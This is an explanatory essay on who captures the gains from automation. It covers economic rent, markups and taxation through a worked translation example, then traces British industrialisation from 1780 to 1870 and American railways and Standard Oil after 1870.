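# Who captures the gains from automation: ownership, market power and lobbying from the Industrial Revolution to AI

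## How automation's gains reach people, and where owners can keep them

Automation is the use of machines, and now software, to do work that people used to do. It usually pays because the machine makes the same goods with fewer resources. The saving may go to buyers as lower prices, workers as higher wages, shareholders as profit, or the public through taxes. Economists have argued over this division since the first mechanised mills, and artificial intelligence (AI) that can do office work has reopened the argument. A recurring fear is that the people who own the machines will keep most of the gain and then use the money to stop governments from sharing it out. Testing that fear requires a few terms from economics, which are easiest to explain with a small invented example.

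### A $60 saving

Suppose translating a long contract costs $100 by hand and $40 by machine, a saving of $60. The $40 covers electricity, a few staff and a normal return on the money invested in the machine. A normal return is the lowest expected profit, given the risk, that would persuade an investor to buy the machine, so it counts as a cost.

Under full competition, many firms own such machines, and a firm that charges $45 loses its customers to one that charges $44, until the price falls to $40. The firms earn only their normal return, and the buyer, who used to pay $100, keeps the whole $60 gain. Economists measure the buyer's gain by consumer surplus, the most a buyer would have been willing to pay minus the price paid. A buyer willing to pay $120 had a surplus of $20 when translation was done by hand and has $80 now.

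If one firm owns the only machine, it can charge $99 and take every customer, because human translators still charge $100. The buyer gains $1, and the owner collects $59 above its $40 cost. That $59 is economic rent, which is income above what it takes to bring an asset, worker or investment into use. The firm can collect it because it has market power, the ability to hold its price above the competitive level. The usual measure of market power is the markup, or price divided by marginal cost (the cost of one more unit). Here the markup is about 2.5, compared with 1 under competition. Some textbooks, including CORE Econ's *Glossary*, instead divide the gap between price and cost by the price, so markups from different sources are not always comparable.

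If the government then taxes the rent at 50%, it collects $29.50 and leaves the owner $29.50. The owner keeps the price at $99 because that price still earns the most after the tax.

| | Price | Buyer gains | Owner keeps | Government collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full competition | $40 | $60 | $0 | $0 |
| One owner | $99 | $1 | $59 | $0 |
| One owner, 50% tax on rent | $99 | $1 | $29.50 | $29.50 |

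The economist Kenneth Arrow's *Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) considers an inventor who licenses a cheaper production method to competing firms for a royalty. The firms can always go back to the old method, so its cost caps the product's new price. If the saving is moderate, the inventor sets a royalty that keeps the price at the old cost and takes the entire benefit. Buyers gain only when the saving is so large that the inventor's most profitable price is below the old cost.

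Whether $60 is that large depends on how much buyers will pay. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises and reaches zero at $200, the owner would like to charge $120 but can't, so it settles for $99. If demand reaches zero at $140 instead, the best price is $90, because the extra sales bring in more than the owner loses by cutting the price. Even a monopolist would then give up $10 of the $60 on each contract and keep $50.

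The table should also include the translators. If the whole $100 used to go to them and their next best job pays $70 for the same hours, they lose $30 on every contract the machine takes. The total gain is then $30 rather than $60. The saving in the firm's accounts equals the gain to society only if displaced workers find other work that pays as well.

Displaced workers' fallback pay also limits what the owner can charge. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models an AI supplier that must keep its price low enough to stop customers going back to human labour, while displaced workers' wages fall as they crowd into other jobs. If translators will now work for $70, the most the owner can charge drops from $99 to $69. Buyers gain $31, but $30 of that comes out of the translators' pay. Of the $30 that the machine actually saves, the owner still takes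 $29. A falling price is therefore weaker evidence of shared gains than it seems.

### Capital share, rent and ownership

The labour share is the fraction of national or company income that goes to workers. The capital share is the fraction that goes to owners, and it includes both normal returns and rents. A high capital share, high rents and concentrated ownership can each occur without the others, though people tend to conflate them in public argument.

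A high capital share, rents and concentrated ownership don't always occur together. A pension fund with millions of members might own a fully automated warehouse in a competitive market. Almost all of the warehouse's income would go to capital, but none of it would be rent, and ownership would be spread very widely. Wages can also include rents. A licence that keeps newcomers out of a profession lets its holders earn more than it would take to keep them in the job, and the excess is counted as labour income. The translators' lost $30 was a rent of this sort, which CORE Econ calls an employment rent. Ownership can also be highly concentrated where there is little profit to collect. If a few families owned every workshop in a town where tools were cheap and the workshops undercut each other daily, they would earn very little from owning them.

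A rise in capital's share of income does not necessarily increase inequality between people. In *Increasing Capital Income Share and its Effect on Personal Income Inequality*, Branko Milanovic finds that for it to do so, capital income has to be concentrated and has to go to people whose incomes are already high. As an example with invented numbers, if the richest tenth earn 30% of all wages and 90% of all capital income, they receive 50% of all income when the capital share is one third, which is about its present size according to Korinek and Lockwood (2026) in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. If the capital share rises to one half, they receive 60%. If they received only 30% of capital income, their share of all income would be 30% both before and after the rise.

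Real societies fall somewhere between those cases, and their position changes over time. *Homoploutia* (2020), whose title is a coined word for having high income from both capital and labor, reports that a growing share of Americans with high capital income also have high pay. "Capitalists against workers" therefore describes the country less well than it once did, but this overlap does not make the country more equal. *Capital Shares and Income Inequality*, a long-run historical study, notes that the link between capital's share of income and income inequality depends on technology and institutions and may change over time.

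### Where rents come from

A rent lasts only while something keeps competitors out. For a new technology, the obvious barrier is a patent, an exclusive right to an invention for a set number of years. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* that any number of firms could use the same idea at once without using it up, but patents and secrecy can shut them out. When a patent expires, competition can quickly pass the benefit to consumers. Where many equally able people are free to try inventing, the expected rent falls to zero, although a few still make fortunes and most earn little.

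Economies of scale can also keep rivals out, even without a patent. Suppose the translation machine cost a great deal to develop and each contract then costs $40 to translate. A potential rival knows that if it builds its own machine, the incumbent can cut its price to $40, and the rival will never recover its development costs. So it stays out, and the price stays at $99. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) find strong economies of scale in foundation models, the large general-purpose AI systems on which other products run, and see a risk that one firm will come to dominate the market. Network effects, which also favor large firms, arise when each new user makes a product more valuable to existing users, as with a telephone system. A rival with a better product but no users therefore has little to offer.

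Other rents come from owning something that nobody can make more of. Land is the classic case. Korinek and Lockwood add radio spectrum, satellite orbits, the rare earth deposits that computing hardware needs, and certain datasets. They note that some of these only look fixed in the short run, since people search for more rare earths when the price is high. For AI, Athey and Scott Morton name advanced chips, foundation models, proprietary data and the distribution channels (phone operating systems, office software) through which AI products reach users.

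Owners can also keep gains through legal privilege. In 1600, the English Crown gave the East India Company a fifteen-year trade monopoly. The company lent money to the Treasury, lobbied and paid bribes each time the privilege came up for renewal, and kept part of it until 1833 (Zingales, 2017, *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*).

That is the extreme case, and many advantages do not last. Zingales also describes Blockbuster, the American video rental chain, whose network of shops looked like a huge barrier to entry until people could rent films over the internet. Evidence on AI is mixed so far, and using the technology seems to put a firm in a quite different position from owning the ideas behind it. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), published on the OECD's AI site, finds no significant rise in market power among firms that adopt older, non-generative kinds of AI, but finds faster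 growth in markups alongside AI patenting.

### Four routes, and what blocks them

Automation's gains reach people who do not own the machines through lower prices, higher wages and tax-funded benefits. A fourth route is wider share ownership, which makes more people owners. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) adds shorter working hours, which are in effect wages taken as time off.

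Market power stops automation's gains from reaching people through lower prices, as in the $99 example. Even when prices fall, the people who spend the most benefit the most. Korinek and Stiglitz think that taxing economic rents and spending the money on low-paid workers who lose from a new technology may help those workers more than cheaper goods would.

Automation's effect on wages depends on whether it replaces workers or makes them more useful. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) model three kinds of worker. In their model, pay falls for workers whose tasks AI can do, rises faster than total output for those who build AI, and keeps pace with output for those in neither group, such as doctors and teachers. Employers with strong bargaining power can further limit how much of the gains reaches workers as wages.

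Theorists disagree about whether monopoly makes things worse for the workers whom AI replaces. In Jackson and Kanik's model, a single AI supplier charges more, so firms adopt AI more slowly and replaceable workers' pay falls by less, but the total gain is smaller. Athey and Scott Morton describe conditions for a "double harm", in which such workers lose when cheap AI arrives and lose again when its price rises. The effect of monopoly depends largely on where the profit goes. Athey and Scott Morton's AI supplier is foreign, so its fees leave the country, while Jackson and Kanik's monopolist is at home and can be taxed. Lehr and Restrepo (2025) favor low prices, with a possible exception for the very short run, when sudden job losses are the bigger worry.

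Automation's gains reach people through ownership only if they own shares and the rent reaches shareholders. The rent may instead stay inside the firm or go to managers, suppliers or investors abroad. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) assumes in its baseline simulation that 45% of automation rents reach households at home. Nobody has measured this share, but the assumption illustrates how much of the income from automation may never reach households in the country where it takes place.

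Taxes and transfers can in principle reach any gains the other routes miss. A tax on pure rent is unusually attractive because the owner would have gone ahead for less. Korinek and Lockwood say that such a tax does not reduce efficiency, whereas a tax on normal returns discourages investment. But rent and normal returns are hard to tell apart. The $40 in the example covered buying and running the machine, but not inventing it. Suppose invention cost the equivalent of $9 a contract, and only one such project in four succeeds. Investors then need $36 a contract from the success to cover all four projects, so only $23 of the owner's $59 is pure rent. A 50% tax on the full $59 would leave $29.50, less than the $36 investors need, and they would not have paid for the research if they had expected the tax.

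It is unclear how often taxing innovators' profits would discourage innovation. Korinek and Stiglitz think Bill Gates would not have behaved differently had he known from the start that the government would take half of his returns above $10 billion. They are probably right about rewards of that size. But an ordinary inventor who succeeds once in four attempts needs that success to make up for three failures, so a tax on it is more likely to discourage them. Proposals to tax AI's rents have to account for both cases. Taxation also faces a political obstacle, because owners influence how much the law allows governments to take.

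### Dividing the owner's $59

A company's gain ends up with households. Suppose ten households own the firm, and the richest holds 90% of the shares. If the firm pays out its $59 gain, the richest household receives $53.10 and the other nine split $5.90, about 66 cents each. Whichever of those nine buys the translation saves another dollar.

With the 50% tax on rent and the proceeds split equally among all ten households, the richest ends up with $29.50 and each of the others with about $3.28. Under full competition, with all ten buying the service equally often, each would average $6 a contract. So the other nine do better, at least as buyers, under competition than under the taxed monopoly.

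The 90% is close to the American figure. According to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026), households between the middle of the wealth ranking and the top tenth held 11.6% of these assets in early 2026. The Federal Reserve puts the bottom half's share at 1.1%, which leaves about 87% for the top tenth. The figures include shares in privately held corporations as well as listed ones, according to a note to the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts*.

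American households hold more of their wealth in shares than they used to, so more of it depends on company profits. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that shares made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, up from about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000. But that upper-middle group, just below the top, has a smaller claim on those profits, because its portion of the shares has fallen from 21.2% in mid-2002 to 11.6% now.

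### The claim in two steps

The fear described at the start can be stated as two claims that evidence could contradict. First, owners obtain the gains from automation, as rents that persist and go to few people. Second, owners use those gains to stop redistribution through taxes, competition law or rules that strengthen workers' bargaining power. Zingales calls this combination a "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that came to rule Florence, because money buys political power, which makes more money. He thinks market power increases both a firm's ability to influence politics and its need to, because a firm with large rents has more to fear from the state. Korinek and Stiglitz raise the same possibility for innovators who grow ever richer in a political system where money matters.

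Evidence against step one would include prices falling about as fast as costs, provided that lower pay for displaced workers wasn't what made the price cuts possible. It would also count against the step if profits settled near the normal return once failed projects were averaged in, if typical wages kept up with output per worker, or if shareholding spread so widely that high profits reached most households. A few years of very high profit would not establish the step, since Blockbuster had those too. A rising capital share would not establish it either, because it could consist entirely of normal returns.

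Step two is harder to test, because owners can spend heavily on politics and change nothing, and a tax can fail for unrelated reasons, such as voters disliking it or legislators fearing that investment will move abroad. A run of laws that owners spent heavily to fight and still lost would count against the step, provided that the laws stayed in force and shifted real income. Zingales himself gives possible examples in the American reforms of the early twentieth century, which curbed the political power of big business. He treats the circle as a risk whose size depends on factors such as campaign finance law, the media and the independence of the courts.

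Step two would also be less plausible if owners backed redistribution and kept backing it once a specific bill threatened their own income. Korinek and Stiglitz give a reason they might. In a democracy, workers who lose from a technology can vote against it, so innovators as a group benefit from compensating them. But each innovator does better by avoiding tax and leaving others to pay the compensation. Some AI executives have already voiced support for redistribution. Jackson and Kanik quote Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, saying in 2025 that the answer will "involve taxes on people like me".

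## Britain, 1780–1870: machinery, wages and the vote

Britain was the first country to mechanise a large industry, and it did so when landowners dominated Parliament and fewer than one man in ten could vote. If owners can keep the gains from machines and use the law to protect them, early industrial Britain should provide the clearest evidence. Historians broadly agree that some trades suffered badly, but they disagree about whether workers as a whole fell behind and how much Parliament affected the outcome.

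### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels, a German textile manufacturer's son who had worked in Manchester, wrote in 1845 that English industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) argues that Engels was largely right about the decades just before he wrote. On Allen's figures, output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose only 12%, with no increase from 1800 to 1830.

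Most of the difference between output growth and wage growth went to profits. Capital's share of national income rose from about 20% in the late eighteenth century to over 40% in the middle of the nineteenth, and the yearly return on capital rose from near 10% to above 20%. Between 1840 and 1900, however, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising 123% compared with 90%.

It is hard to say how much of that profit was economic rent. Most businesses had no outside shareholders, so the profit figures mix the return on machines and buildings with the reward for the owner's business skill. Cotton, the most mechanised industry, was also fiercely competitive. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) point out in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that Richard Arkwright made a fortune from spinning machinery, but Samuel Crompton, who invented a better machine, died poor. Business records that Allen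 cites suggest that cotton firms earned returns of 9% to 13% a year around 1800, less than a monopolist would be expected to earn.

### Why the wage series disagree

Nobody at the time recorded average pay. To estimate real wages, historians collect wages for individual trades, weight them by the number of people in each, and divide the result by the price of a typical basket of goods. Modest disagreements about prices can therefore lead to large ones about living standards. For example, if money wages rose 50%, real wages rose about 15% if prices rose 30%, but 25% if prices rose 20%.

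The pessimists' main source is Charles Feinstein's *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998), which estimates manual workers' earnings and then allows for unemployment, dependants and the costs of living in towns. By that estimate, a typical working-class family was less than 15% better off in the 1850s than in the 1780s. Gregory Clark, the leading optimist, used building workers' pay in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (2005). His *Average Earnings and Retail Prices, UK, 1209-2010* (2011) describes a later series that also covers farm workers and coal miners.

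Clark's and Feinstein's estimates of money wages move almost together after 1820. They differ between 1795 and 1815, mainly in farm wages. Feinstein took his farm wages from an old series by the statistician Arthur Bowley, though he worried that it had no reliable benchmark between 1795 and 1824, while Clark compiled a new series.

The prices matter more. Clark's basket covers what all earners bought, including the middle classes, so it includes servants and housewares. It also gives some weight to gas lighting, which by the 1850s cost about a sixth as much as the same light from candles. Clark estimates the price of bread from the cost of wheat, labour and fuel, because officials regulated the London loaf until 1815 and he suspects that its quality varied. Allen's paper *Pessimism Preserved* (2007) combines what he considers the best parts of both price indexes and gets a result much closer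 to Feinstein's.

Estimates of real wage growth still vary widely. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Nicholas Crafts (2020) sets out the rival estimates, including a recent one by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf. He also recalculates the growth of output per worker as 38% to 39%, instead of Allen's 46%.

| Estimate | Growth, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Real wages: Feinstein | 12% |
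| Real wages: Feinstein's pay, Allen's prices | 18% |
| Real wages: Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages: Clark | 46.5% |
| Output per worker: Crafts | 38–39% |

Clark's figures show no gap to explain. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the optimists' wage data, but argues that Allen is wrong to use the cost of living when calculating labour's share of national income, and that wages should be compared with the prices of what the country produced. Workers spent their wages on bread and rent, while the cloth their employers sold was quickly getting cheaper, so an employer might have to sell more and more cloth to pay a wage that bought a weaver's family no more food. On Crafts's measure, labour's share barely changed, from 55.8% in 1800 to 59.2% in 1840. Profits still rose from 17.2% of national income in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, but almost entirely at the expense of land rents, which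 fell from 21.8% to 8.5%. Crafts calls this a transfer between old rich and new rich.

Allen had partly anticipated the point. Using money values throughout, which avoids the choice of yardstick, he found that labour's share fell from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. But his later work, which starts from contemporaries' tables of income by class, puts the share at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846. The case for a large shift from wages to profits therefore looks weaker than it did in 2009, and weaker than the case that ordinary people's living standards rose slowly.

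Some of the missing gain went abroad. Competition among mill owners passed the savings from machinery on to buyers, as in the first row of the translation example, but many of those buyers were foreign. Between 1801 and 1840, the price of Britain's exports fell by about 44% relative to the price of its imports.

### Ricardo changes his mind

In 1819 David Ricardo, a stockbroker who became the leading economist of the day, told the House of Commons as a new member that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he said he had changed his mind, in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He wrote that the workers' belief that machines often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

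He argues from the example of a capitalist who has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 for wages. Each year the workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000. That replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000, which the owner spends.

One year the owner sets half the workers to build a machine. At the end of the year there is a machine worth £7,500 but only £7,500 of necessities, because only half the workforce was making them. The owner spends the usual £2,000, which leaves £5,500 to pay wages the next year. From then on the machine and the smaller workforce need to produce only £7,500 a year for the owner to be as well off as before. If the machine is slightly better than that, and output is £8,000, the owner is richer. (The last row below is an addition to Ricardo's figures, and the table leaves out repairs.)

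| | Wages paid | Output | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | £13,000 | £15,000 | £2,000 |
| With the machine | £5,500 | £7,500 | £2,000 |
| With a slightly better machine | £5,500 | £8,000 | £2,500 |

Profit has risen by a quarter, while the money available for wages has fallen by more than half. At £26 a year per worker, that cuts the number of jobs from 500 to about 210. The owner needs neither a monopoly nor help from Parliament to gain in this way. It is possible because an owner cares about what is left after wages, whereas workers depend on the total before wages are paid.

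Ricardo thought the outcome would usually be less harmful than this, because owners tended to introduce machines gradually and pay for them from new savings rather than from the wage bill. Cheaper goods would also let owners save more, and they would use those savings to hire people. In the last row, an owner who put the extra £500 a year into wages would take 15 years to get the wage bill back to £13,000. Ricardo also opposed discouraging machinery, because capital would then go abroad and employ no one in Britain. Later economists dropped the idea that a fixed stock of goods limits what employers can pay, but his central worry survives in modern models of machines replacing labour.

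Acemoglu and Johnson suspect that events changed Ricardo's mind, because in 1817 he had considered and rejected a similar argument from another economist, John Barton. Ricardo sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief while handloom weavers were protesting about their pay. Acemoglu and Johnson concede that nobody has found the moment when he changed his mind.

### The handloom weavers

Handloom weavers first gained from machines and then lost to them. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took over 50,000 hours in the early 1700s. Crompton's machine cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780, and by about 1795 it took 300. Yarn became cheap and plentiful, which raised demand for weavers. Weaving was easy to learn, needed little equipment and could be done at home, so people took it up in large numbers, including many spinners who had lost their work. The number of handloom weavers rose from 37,000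 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, according to figures Crafts cites. Their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to a peak of 276 pence in 1805.

By 1830 handloom weavers' pay was back to 75 pence. Real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820 alone, according to Acemoglu and Johnson, who treat the power loom as the main cause. The timing makes it only part of the explanation, because Britain had few power looms by then. Edward Baines, a contemporary historian of the industry, counted about 14,000 in 1820, against 240,000 handloom weavers. Much of the fall in pay came while the trade was still growing, which suggests that overcrowding and slumps in demand during and after the war contributed. The power loom made recovery impossible, and by 1850 only 43,000 handloom weavers were left.

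The historian E. P. Thompson, on whom Acemoglu and Johnson draw, stressed that people who moved into the mills lost control over their own day. Instead of working at home at their own pace, they worked long, monotonous hours under an overseer. A wage index does not measure this loss. Some historians think the working year also grew longer. If so, part of the small rise in average earnings was payment for more work.

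### What owners did with Parliament

The weavers asked Parliament for help, but in 1808 the Commons rejected a minimum wage for cotton weavers, and in 1813 Parliament repealed the old laws that let magistrates set wages. Parliament was more willing to act against workers. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 made it a crime for them to band together for higher pay or shorter hours, with up to three months in jail. The law also forbade employers to combine, but the authorities hardly ever enforced that part. In 1812, after bands of workers known as Luddites had smashed hundreds of knitting frames in the Midlands, Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. In August 1819, mounted troops killed demonstrators while breaking up a rally for parliamentary reform in Manchester, where perhaps 60,000 people had gathered, many of them weavers. The killings became known as Peterloo.

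Acemoglu and Johnson consider the lack of votes and bargaining rights critical to explaining why workers did not share in the early gains. This seems too strong for the weavers. Parliament repealed the Combination Acts in 1824 and, after a wave of strikes, restricted unions again in 1825, but left them free to bargain over wages and hours. Weavers' pay still kept falling, and unions could do little about it because anyone could enter the trade and machines could do the work.

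The best evidence that the law held wages down comes from Master and Servant law, under which a worker who quit before a contract ended committed a crime and could go to prison, while an employer who broke the same contract faced only a civil claim. *Coercive Contract Enforcement* (2013), by Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman, studies the prosecutions, which numbered around 10,000 a year in the law's last decades. When the price of textiles, iron or coal jumped, demand for workers rose, and so did prosecutions in the districts that produced those goods. Employers were using the courts to keep workers whom rivals would have paid more. After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties in 1875, wages rose faster in counties that had prosecuted more. Naidu and Yuchtman add that the contracts gave workers steadier pay in return for lower wages, but the law still let employers keep income that competition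 would have passed to workers.

The Corn Laws are a more awkward case because they set owners against each other. From 1815 they kept out foreign wheat ("corn" meant grain) until the British price reached 80 shillings a quarter (eight bushels), and from 1828 a sliding tariff had much the same effect. Landowners wanted expensive grain because it supported farm rents. Manufacturers wanted cheap grain because expensive bread pushed up the wages they had to pay, and because foreigners who could not sell wheat to Britain had less money to buy British cloth. Food was about half of household spending in Clark's index, so a tariff that raised food prices by 10% would have cut real wages by nearly 5%, a serious loss when real wages may have grown by 12% in total over 60 years. Rent still fell from 18.3% of national income in 1800 to 12.5% in 1840, even though the Corn Laws were in force for most of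 that time and Parliament was full of landlords.

### Slow wages without a rigged Parliament

Several explanations for slow wage growth do not depend on political capture, and the simplest is war. Britain fought France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, when bad harvests and disrupted trade made food expensive and the government borrowed savings that might have gone into industry. But war cannot explain why real wages were still flat in the 1820s.

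Population growth is a stronger candidate. The population grew by 0.36% a year between 1700 and 1770 and by 1.13% a year over the next half-century. Crafts calculates that, in the economy of earlier centuries, the extra people would have cut real wages by about a quarter, so on this view any rise was an achievement. There was also less to share out than one might expect from the famous inventions. Steam power added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4% of workers. Most people worked in trades that the new technology had hardly touched, so the average wage could not rise quickly however fairly employers divided the proceeds.

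Allen's own explanation is that capital was scarce. He estimates that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (how readily producers swapped one for the other) was about 0.2 in 1810, a very low figure. Each new job required tools, a workshop and a house in a growing town, and there was little scope for making do with less. New technology therefore made capital more valuable, which benefited the people who owned it. But they were also the only people who saved, putting aside about a fifth of their profits. Investment rose from roughly 6% of national output in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. By mid-century capital was no longer scarce, and from then on wages rose with output.

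Allen turned this into a simulation, fitted it to the division of income in 1770 and 1860, and found that it reproduced the timing of the pause in between. When he ran it without population growth, the pause disappeared. But population growth cannot fully explain the pause, because the population grew as fast after 1860 as before, yet wages rose.

Allen's model leaves out Parliament and still produces stagnant wages, which weakens the claim that owners' political power was the main cause. That power may still have contributed. The model assumes that employers pay workers the full value of what one more worker adds, so it cannot show whether the law was holding wages down. It also rests on the claim that income had to shift towards property owners because nobody else would pay for the factories and houses. That follows only if workers could not save and the state would not invest on their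 behalf. If Crafts is right that labour's share hardly fell, the shift that the model explains was much smaller than Allen thought.

### How owners lost some of the fights

Between 1833 and 1875, Parliament bit by bit repealed many of the laws that had favoured owners and passed some that owners disliked. The split between landowners and industrialists made this easier.

Manufacturers financed the Anti-Corn Law League, a national campaign that started in Manchester in the late 1830s. In 1846, with potato blight spreading in Ireland, the Conservative prime minister Robert Peel repealed the Corn Laws with opposition votes, while about two thirds of his own party voted against him. Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey, in *From the Corn Laws to Free Trade* (2006), argues that many landowners had by then also invested in industry and railways, which made them less afraid of free trade. Repeal was still a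 defeat for landowners, and the winners included the manufacturers who had funded the campaign.

On factory hours, many landowning members of Parliament sided with workers against manufacturers. The Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills, limited the hours of older ones, and created inspectors to enforce it. The Ten Hours Act of 1847 limited the working day for women and teenagers. These laws cost the landowners nothing. Some supported them for humane reasons, and in 1847 some were glad to get back at the manufacturers who had just defeated them over the Corn Laws.

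The Second Reform Act of 1867 gave the vote to many working men in towns. Parliament then recognised trade unions in 1871, and in 1875 it legalised peaceful picketing and ended most criminal penalties for breaking a work contract. On Allen's figures, real wages were already growing by 0.86% a year between 1830 and 1860, before most working men could vote and before unions had secure legal standing. Political reform therefore did not start the rise in wages, though it may have added to it. From 1860 to 1900, real wages grew by 1.61% a year, faster than output per worker, which grew by 1.03%. But cheap American grain arrived in the same decades, and it is hard to separate its effect on real wages from that of political reform.

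### Why the elite shared the vote

Parliament widened the franchise in 1832 and 1867, and both times people who already had power voted to dilute it. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that the elite gives up some power to avoid losing everything. In their account, when the poor are angry and organised, the rich can try to calm them by promising higher taxes on property. This fails because the poor know the rich can break the promise once the unrest ends. The vote is harder to take back, and it lets the poor protect their gains after they are no longer organised.

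There is fairly good evidence that fear of revolution contributed to the 1832 Reform Act. In 1830, farm labourers across southern England rioted and destroyed threshing machines, which had taken away their winter work. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck, in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), mapped these "Swing" riots and found that constituencies with more riots nearby elected more supporters of reform in 1831. A labour-saving machine therefore seems to have led indirectly to a wider franchise, but the labourers gained nothing from it. The Act gave the vote mainly to middle-class householders and moved seats to industrial towns such as Manchester, while most working men still could not vote. It placated the people who might have led a revolution, a narrower concession than the theory describes.

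The Chartists are a bigger problem for Acemoglu and Robinson's theory. Between 1838 and 1848 they organised the largest working-class movement of the century, collected millions of signatures for votes for all men, and in places took up arms. Parliament refused them each time, and the government relied on troops and arrests. When Parliament did extend the vote in 1867, the threat was fairly mild. Crowds had torn down the railings of Hyde Park the summer before, but revolution did not look close. Many historians put more weight on party rivalry. Benjamin Disraeli, who led the minority Conservative government in the Commons, accepted one radical amendment after another to pass a reform bill before the Liberals could. The memory of the Chartists may have contributed, as Acemoglu and Robinson can reply, but a theory that allows for delays of twenty years is difficult to test.

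Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico give a third account in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004). They argue that politicians can win over a small electorate with favours, but as the electorate grows, favours become too expensive and politicians have to offer things that benefit everyone, such as clean water and drains. Much of the elite wanted these services more than favours, so it gained from a larger electorate. Growing industrial towns needed such services, but Aidt, Martin Daunton and Jayasri Dutta found in *The Retrenchment Hypothesis* (2010) that widening the local franchise at first went with *lower* town spending on them, because the new middle-class voters paid the local taxes. Spending rose only once poorer people could vote too.

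Fear of unrest explains the Reform Act of 1832 better than that of 1867, while party competition better explains the later act. Neither act led to much redistribution through taxes for decades. Parliament introduced old-age pensions in 1908 and did not pass a budget openly intended to tax the rich for social spending until 1910, more than forty years after working men in the towns got the vote.

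## The United States, 1870–1979: from trusts to widely shared growth

Competition forced British cotton mill owners to pass much of their cost savings on to customers, but the great American fortunes of the decades after the Civil War came from railways and oil, where a few firms could keep rivals out. Most white American men had the vote long before British working men did, so voters could press early for laws against those firms. Congress passed the first in 1887. On the usual estimates, though, there was no large and lasting fall in the richest Americans' share of income until the 1940s.

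### Railways, public land and Crédit Mobilier

Most of a railway's cost is in the track. Once that exists, carrying another wagon costs little, so where two railways joined the same cities, each had reason to cut its rates to win traffic from the other. Shippers in a farm town with only one railway didn't benefit from this competition, and often paid more for a short haul than Chicago merchants paid for a long one over the same rails. The railways tried to end the rate wars by forming pools, in which competing lines agreed to divide traffic or revenue. Pools kept collapsing because any member could gain by secretly undercutting the agreed rate, and no court would enforce the agreement.

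The public supplied much of the capital. Between 1850 and 1871 Congress gave railways about 130 million acres, nearly the area of France, and it lent the companies building the first line to the Pacific between $16,000 and $48,000 a mile, depending on the terrain. The Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*, a libertarian history, describes how promoters turned such aid into private profit. They put in almost no money and sold bonds to the public. They then hired a construction company they also owned, which charged the railway far more than the work cost, and the railway's other investors bore the loss.

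Crédit Mobilier was the Union Pacific's construction company. In the winter of 1867–68 Oakes Ames, a Massachusetts congressman and one of its main investors, sold shares to other members of Congress at face value, though they were worth much more. Some members paid nothing up front and paid for the shares out of their dividends. A newspaper exposed the sales in 1872. The House censured Ames and one colleague but expelled nobody, and no one went to prison. Congress had already granted the railroad its land and loans in 1862 and 1864, so the shares cannot have bought those. Ames seems to have wanted Congress to leave the company alone, a favor that costs less to buy than a law and is harder to detect.

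It is less clear how much of the promoters' profit was rent. Robert Fogel, in *The Union Pacific Railroad* (1960), put the profit at $13 million to $16.5 million, well below what contemporaries believed, and thought much of it was fair pay for a venture many investors expected to fail. He also estimated that in the 1870s the line earned 11.6% a year on its cost, while the annual return to the country as a whole was 29.9%. Much of the difference went to landowners near the track.

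Shippers gained too. The average charge for carrying a ton of freight one mile fell from about 1.9 cents in 1870 to 0.73 cents in 1900. Prices in general fell by perhaps 40% over those years, so the real charge fell by a little over a third.

### How Standard Oil used the railways

John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined crude oil into kerosene, the lamp fuel used in most homes that had no gas supply. Refineries were cheap to build, and by 1872 the country had about three times as much refining capacity as it needed. A refiner could keep earning above-normal profits only by controlling something that rivals could not easily copy, and transport was the obvious candidate.

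From 1868, railways gave Standard Oil rebates, which were secret refunds of part of the published rate. In 1871 the major lines planned to go further through a venture called the South Improvement Company, which would favour one large refiner in each of four refining centres. Crane (2012), in *Were Standard Oil's Railroad Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?*, reports that on a published rate of $2.00 a barrel, the favoured refiner would get back $0.50 on its own oil and a further $0.50, called a drawback, on every barrel that an independent refiner shipped. If the favoured refiner shipped 1,000 barrels and its rivals together shipped another 1,000, the rivals would pay $2,000. The favoured refiner would pay $1,500 after its rebate and collect $500 of the rivals' payment, so its net cost would be $1,000, half of theirs.

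In return, it would move its shipments between railways so that each line carried an agreed share of the traffic. Granitz and Klein (1996) argue in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"* that this service explains the whole monopoly. On this account, the railways could not stop each other from cheating on a cartel, but Standard shipped enough oil to enforce it for them. They repaid Standard by helping it buy up other refiners and keep new ones out. The rent therefore arose in transport, where entry was difficult, and Standard took a share.

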